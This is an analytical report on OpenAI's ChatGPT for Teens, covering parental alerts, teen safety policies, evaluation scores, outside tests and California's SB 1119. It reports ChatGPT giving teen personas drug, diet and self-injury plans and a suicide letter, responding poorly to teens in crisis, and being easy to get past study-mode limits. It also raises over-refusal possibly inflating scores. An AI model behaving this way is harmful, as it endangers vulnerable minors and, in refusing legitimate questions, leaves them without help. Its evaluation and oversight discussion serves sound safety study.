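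In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. None of these conversations produced an alert, though some lasted an hour. The only alerts in the assessment were for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

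OpenAI disputed the findings. It told Tech Times UK that linking can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. It also said it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. The Institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That could still fall within "several hours," but Fowler reports failures well beyond that delay.

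The delay may explain some of the missed alerts, but probably not all. A parent who links accounts because they are already worried can't rely on getting an alert that day.

Many families will never link accounts. Torney and Radesky write that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. O'Leary told the Associated Press that OpenAI wants the teen version to be safe without parental controls (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*). The built-in protections therefore matter more than the controls, though they cannot alert a parent when something is wrong.

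The link between the parent's and teenager's accounts ends, along with the teen protections, when OpenAI identifies the teenager as 18. OpenAI says it notifies both people about a week beforehand. If it has the age wrong, the parent cannot verify the teenager's age for them, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A 16-year-old who wants an adult account could therefore leave the mistake uncorrected.

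### ChatGPT for Teens as a product

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a bundle of settings, model instructions, automatic filters and interface changes that ChatGPT applies to known or suspected teenage users. It is not a separate app or model, and it comes with both free and paid personal plans.

Many of ChatGPT's features for teens concern schoolwork. If a 14-year-old uploads a photo of a worksheet, ChatGPT may first remind them to check it for private information. If they ask for the answers, a homework reminder may suggest study mode, which works through a problem with hints and questions. After a long session, ChatGPT may suggest a break. The Under-18 Principles guide all of its replies to the teen. A parent whose account is linked to the teen's can set the hours when the teen can use ChatGPT.

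The study features are easy to get around. Fowler reports that during study hours set by a parent, study mode offered testers a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time. Testers could also leave study mode by deleting the "@study" prefix that ChatGPT added to their message. A parent who wants to keep a teenager off ChatGPT at certain times would need quiet hours, which block access.

OpenAI argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared to use it. Its rival Anthropic instead requires users to enter a birth date showing that they are over 18, according to Semafor. That avoids having to design a teen version, but a 15-year-old can enter a false date there too.

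### Apps that other companies build

ChatGPT for Teens does not cover a homework app or game that another company builds on OpenAI's models. The developer has to decide how to identify minors and how to treat them. The teen safety policies that OpenAI released on March 24, 2026 are meant to help with the second decision.

OpenAI wrote the policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that developers can download and use to classify content. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of content, such as a chatbot's draft reply, and the model checks whether the content breaks the policy. The app can then block a reply that does. Developers can also use the policies to review content after users post it.

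The six policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, body ideals that could harm teenagers, dangerous challenges and similar activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted products or services.

OpenAI developed the policies with Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, an organization that works on AI and children. OpenAI released them as open source so that developers could translate, change and add to them. It says that even experienced teams find it hard to define teen-specific risks precisely, and that vague definitions can cause both gaps in protection and overly broad filtering.

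The list covers less than ChatGPT's own teen rules. It has no separate policy on suicide and self-harm, on helping teenagers keep dangerous secrets, or on emotional reliance. Emotional reliance is hard to catch by filtering one message at a time because it can build up over weeks of individually harmless replies. Everyone.ai has written an additional policy on exclusivity and overreliance to address part of that gap.

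The policies are optional, and OpenAI encourages developers to combine them with other safeguards, including monitoring and user controls. If the developer of a homework app adopts none of these, a 14-year-old who uses it has only the protection of the Model Spec's general rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors.

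## How the principles reach the models and how well the models follow them

Knutsson reported that when OpenAI published the Under-18 Principles, critics objected that the rules were only promises without independent measurement and clear enforcement data. The critics had reason to doubt the rules would work, because earlier versions of the Model Spec had banned excessive agreeableness and the models kept mirroring users in harmful ways. OpenAI released no teen-specific test results with the principles, as GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* pointed out, and published the first ones more than seven months later.

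### From written principles to behavior

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models OpenAI put into ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, explains how the company applies the principles. A system card is a report on a model's training, abilities and safety tests.

OpenAI first turns the principles into age-specific rules in its safety policies, which set the threshold at which a reply becomes a violation. The thresholds are stricter for teenagers on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and services. OpenAI continues to adjust these limits. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that OpenAI would cut the practical information about weapons that ChatGPT gives to minors.

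OpenAI then trains the model on additional safety data meant to stop it from engaging in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encouraging age-restricted challenges or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the company had identified cues from a model that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it.

OpenAI added new teen safety work to the post-training of GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3. Post-training is the stage when a developer shapes how an already capable model behaves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this work makes the protections more consistent when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

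System-level safeguards, such as content filters and break reminders, work outside the model and can fail. Knutsson describes a widely reported case in which internal systems flagged hundreds of messages about self-harm from a teenager who later died by suicide, but the conversations continued. Former safety researchers explained that older moderation systems reviewed messages after the fact. OpenAI says it now uses classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time.

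### The August 2026 scores

The August system card includes OpenAI's first U18 evaluations, which test its models against the teen-specific standards. OpenAI derived the test cases from some of the most challenging real conversations, including adversarial ones. The score is the share of replies that break no policy. OpenAI ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use. It runs its tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, so some failing replies might never reach a teenager.

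| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Sol is the model for Plus and Pro users, and Luna appears to be the new default for free users, who probably include most teenagers. On eating disorders, Sol had 192 failures per 1,000 replies, down from 365 for the June model. On age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, it had 135, down from 275. Luna did about as well in both categories.

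OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the score of 0.808 does not measure how often ChatGPT's ordinary replies about eating disorders break the rules. Suppose teenagers have 100,000 conversations about food and weight, and 1,000 of them are as hard as the test cases. If the model fails in 19.2% of the hard conversations, as in the test, and 0.1% of the rest, it fails 291 times, or in about 0.3% of all the conversations. The other numbers here are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. Even a low overall rate would be only partly reassuring, because about two-thirds of the failures in this example come from the hard conversations, where a bad reply is likely to do the most harm.

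How much the models improved is less clear. OpenAI claims gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content, but also writes that it observed "no statistically significant differences" from the GPT-5.5 versions. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. OpenAI does not say how many cases it used. If each model answered each case once, a standard comparison would find the gap on eating disorders significant with roughly 50 or more cases. Either the test was very small, OpenAI used a stricter criterion, or its statement about significance is wrong.

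The scores give some reason to think the gain on eating disorders is real. All three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI tested scored between 0.635 and 0.657, while both new models scored about 0.81. But the choice of test conversations could exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its general safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If it did the same for the teen tests, a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but in different conversations, would still score higher.

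Emotional reliance is the only category in which both new models scored lower than the June model. The drop is small and may be noise, but there is no sign of progress on a problem that could affect many teenagers. Ortutay cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of American teens used AI chatbots for companionship.

### What the scores leave out

The U18 evaluations count unsafe replies but do not measure whether a teenager got a useful answer. A model that refused every question about eating disorders could score 1.000. OpenAI acknowledges that a tendency to refuse legitimate requests may explain some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores on another test, which measures resistance to users' attempts to get around the model's safety rules. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals in general and reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer of them than earlier models. A separate score for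 unnecessary refusals to teenagers would help show whether the stricter rules are producing the uninformative answers that critics of "extra care" might expect.

Long conversations are another gap. OpenAI's standard tests grade the final reply in a fixed dialogue, but a troubled teenager may talk to ChatGPT for months. OpenAI also has a test, for users of all ages, that grades every reply in a conversation with a simulated user who responds to the model. In that test, the share of acceptable replies on self-harm fell from 96.7% for the June model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate of violations roughly tripled. OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant.

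OpenAI says it saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users, and that it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the real-world result may be more representative. However, OpenAI added the GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna to the Astra card on September 22, and they performed about the same as their GPT-5.6 counterparts in these simulated conversations, so OpenAI had apparently not reversed the drop by then.

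The newer models did better on the teen tests. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains again on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Sol also improved in all six. GPT-6 Luna improved in five and scored lower on self-harm, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI has continued to report on users under 18 in its system cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026).

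These reports partly address the critics' objection, because outsiders can now follow OpenAI's scores from one model to the next. But the scores are not independent measurements, since OpenAI writes the policies, chooses the cases, grades the replies and decides what to publish.

### Tests by outside groups

In 2025, before OpenAI published any scores, a watchdog group tested ChatGPT by having researchers pose as vulnerable 13-year-olds. According to Ortutay, ChatGPT told them how to get drunk and high and how to hide an eating disorder, and it wrote a suicide letter to their parents when asked. It typically warned them about the risky activity, then gave a detailed, personalized plan for drug use, a calorie-restricted diet or self-injury.

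This behavior would clearly break the Under-18 Principles. It also shows why testers have to read the whole reply, because a warning at the top does little good if instructions follow it.

The Youth AI Safety Institute published the main outside test of 2026 on October 7. Its testers tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. They rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe product.

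ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in these tests, which fits its high scores on sexual content in OpenAI's own evaluations. Other protections failed, and the Institute found that some had worsened with the teen version. Press accounts differ on how many failed. KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* says most did, while ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) says some did.

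The most serious findings concern teenagers in crisis. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch, reports that ChatGPT failed on three of the five severe harms the Institute treats as "Red Lines" because it responded inadequately to young users in crisis. The teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots often use to prolong a conversation, but it still used other language that invited teenagers to keep talking, even when the tester was describing a crisis. KQED also reported that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend, which OpenAI had promised to reduce.

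OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The before-and-after comparison does call for caution, because OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models on August 6, less than two weeks before it launched the teen version. A change in the replies could therefore come from the new model rather than the teen settings. That uncertainty does not excuse a poor response to a teenager in crisis.

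Different testing standards probably explain part of the gap between these failures and OpenAI's score of 0.987 on self-harm. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that they don't want to be alive anymore, and ChatGPT replies, "That sounds really painful. I'm here, tell me more." The reply doesn't encourage self-harm or give instructions for it, so it might not break any policy, but a tester looking for a crisis line or a suggestion to find a trusted adult would fail it. ChatGPT is supposed to offer that kind of support under the Under-18 Principles, so the tester's standard is closer to what OpenAI promised.

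The Institute also tested the whole product that teenagers and parents use, including parental alerts, whereas OpenAI's score covers the model's replies. But the Institute's testers were adults writing prompts they thought a teenager might write, and neither its results nor OpenAI's give a failure rate for ordinary use.

Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organization, campaigns for stronger rules and has an interest in finding problems. But it had also worked with OpenAI on safety policies for developers and, as described below, on a proposed law, so the assessment is unlikely to reflect blanket opposition to the company.

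OpenAI could settle some of this disagreement by publishing how often teenagers receive unsafe replies in real conversations. According to Constantin, it has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027, which would be a good place to publish these figures.

### From a ballot measure to SB 1119

By the end of 2025, attorneys general from 42 states had urged major technology companies to add stronger safeguards for children and vulnerable users, Knutsson reported. The fight over a binding law was most intense in California, where lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups at first opposed a bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

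Three months later the two organizations began working together. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which combined two competing ballot initiatives. The measure would require companies to use age assurance, prevent emotional manipulation and simulated romance, give parents more control, and stop advertising aimed at children. Independent auditors would check compliance every year, and the state's attorney general would enforce the rules.

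Senate Bill 1119, by state senator Steve Padilla and assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers many of the same topics. An earlier version provided for annual independent audits, reporting by the attorney general, and a right for public prosecutors and harmed children to sue, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. O'Leary announced OpenAI's support for the bill on August 31, naming independent audits among the requirements it strongly supports. She also wrote that the bill would make companies identify and address safety risks before offering a product to young people.

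Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, as one of 13 bills on children's online safety. The law is named after Adam Raine, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. Companies could be liable if they fail to act.

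SB 1119 turns some of OpenAI's voluntary commitments into legal duties, so missed alerts like those in the Institute's tests could become a legal problem. But if the duty begins only when the chatbot detects a threat, a company whose system detects very little has few alerts to send. Auditors would need to check what the system misses as well as what happens after it detects a threat.

Audits could also provide the independent measurement that critics asked for in December 2025. An auditor with access to OpenAI's data could determine how many cases the U18 evaluations contain, whether the improvements could be due to chance, and how the models perform in ordinary conversations. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors examine and how much they publish.

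### Is OpenAI shaping its own regulation?

Some critics see OpenAI's support for these laws as self-interested. Shortly before the legislature passed SB 1119, Sam Altman tried to speak with Newsom to influence the legislation, according to a Politico report that Gizmodo summarized. On September 9, OpenAI backed four California AI bills, including SB 1119, and called on Congress to set mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Nair, in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls this strategy a "regulatory moat," meaning that OpenAI would use state laws to build a national system that favors established companies.

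Audits and age checks do cost a small company proportionally more than they cost OpenAI, which already has an age prediction system. But by Nair's own account, the national rules OpenAI wants would exempt startups and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Those are some of the competitors one would expect a moat to keep out.

OpenAI presents its support as a continuation of its own policies. O'Leary traces it to the principles for teenagers that Altman set out in 2025, and argues that California should set a strong standard because the federal government has not acted. Common Sense Media stresses that it wrote the January measure itself. OpenAI may still be acting out of self-interest, and its opposition to the earlier bill suggests that it prefers laws it has helped to shape. Child advocates were also divided over SB 1119. A California Legislature analysis of an early version lists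 the Children's Advocacy Institute among its opponents and Encode AI, another advocacy group, among its supporters.

Commercial interests can be hard to separate from safety, as with ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Memory makes ChatGPT more useful and gives people a reason to keep using it, and a chatbot that remembers a teenager's problems may also feel more like a friend. O'Leary praises lawmakers for trying to preserve responsible uses of memory, and argues that it helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns and apply safeguards consistently. The Institute's tests give that argument some support, because only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced parental alerts.
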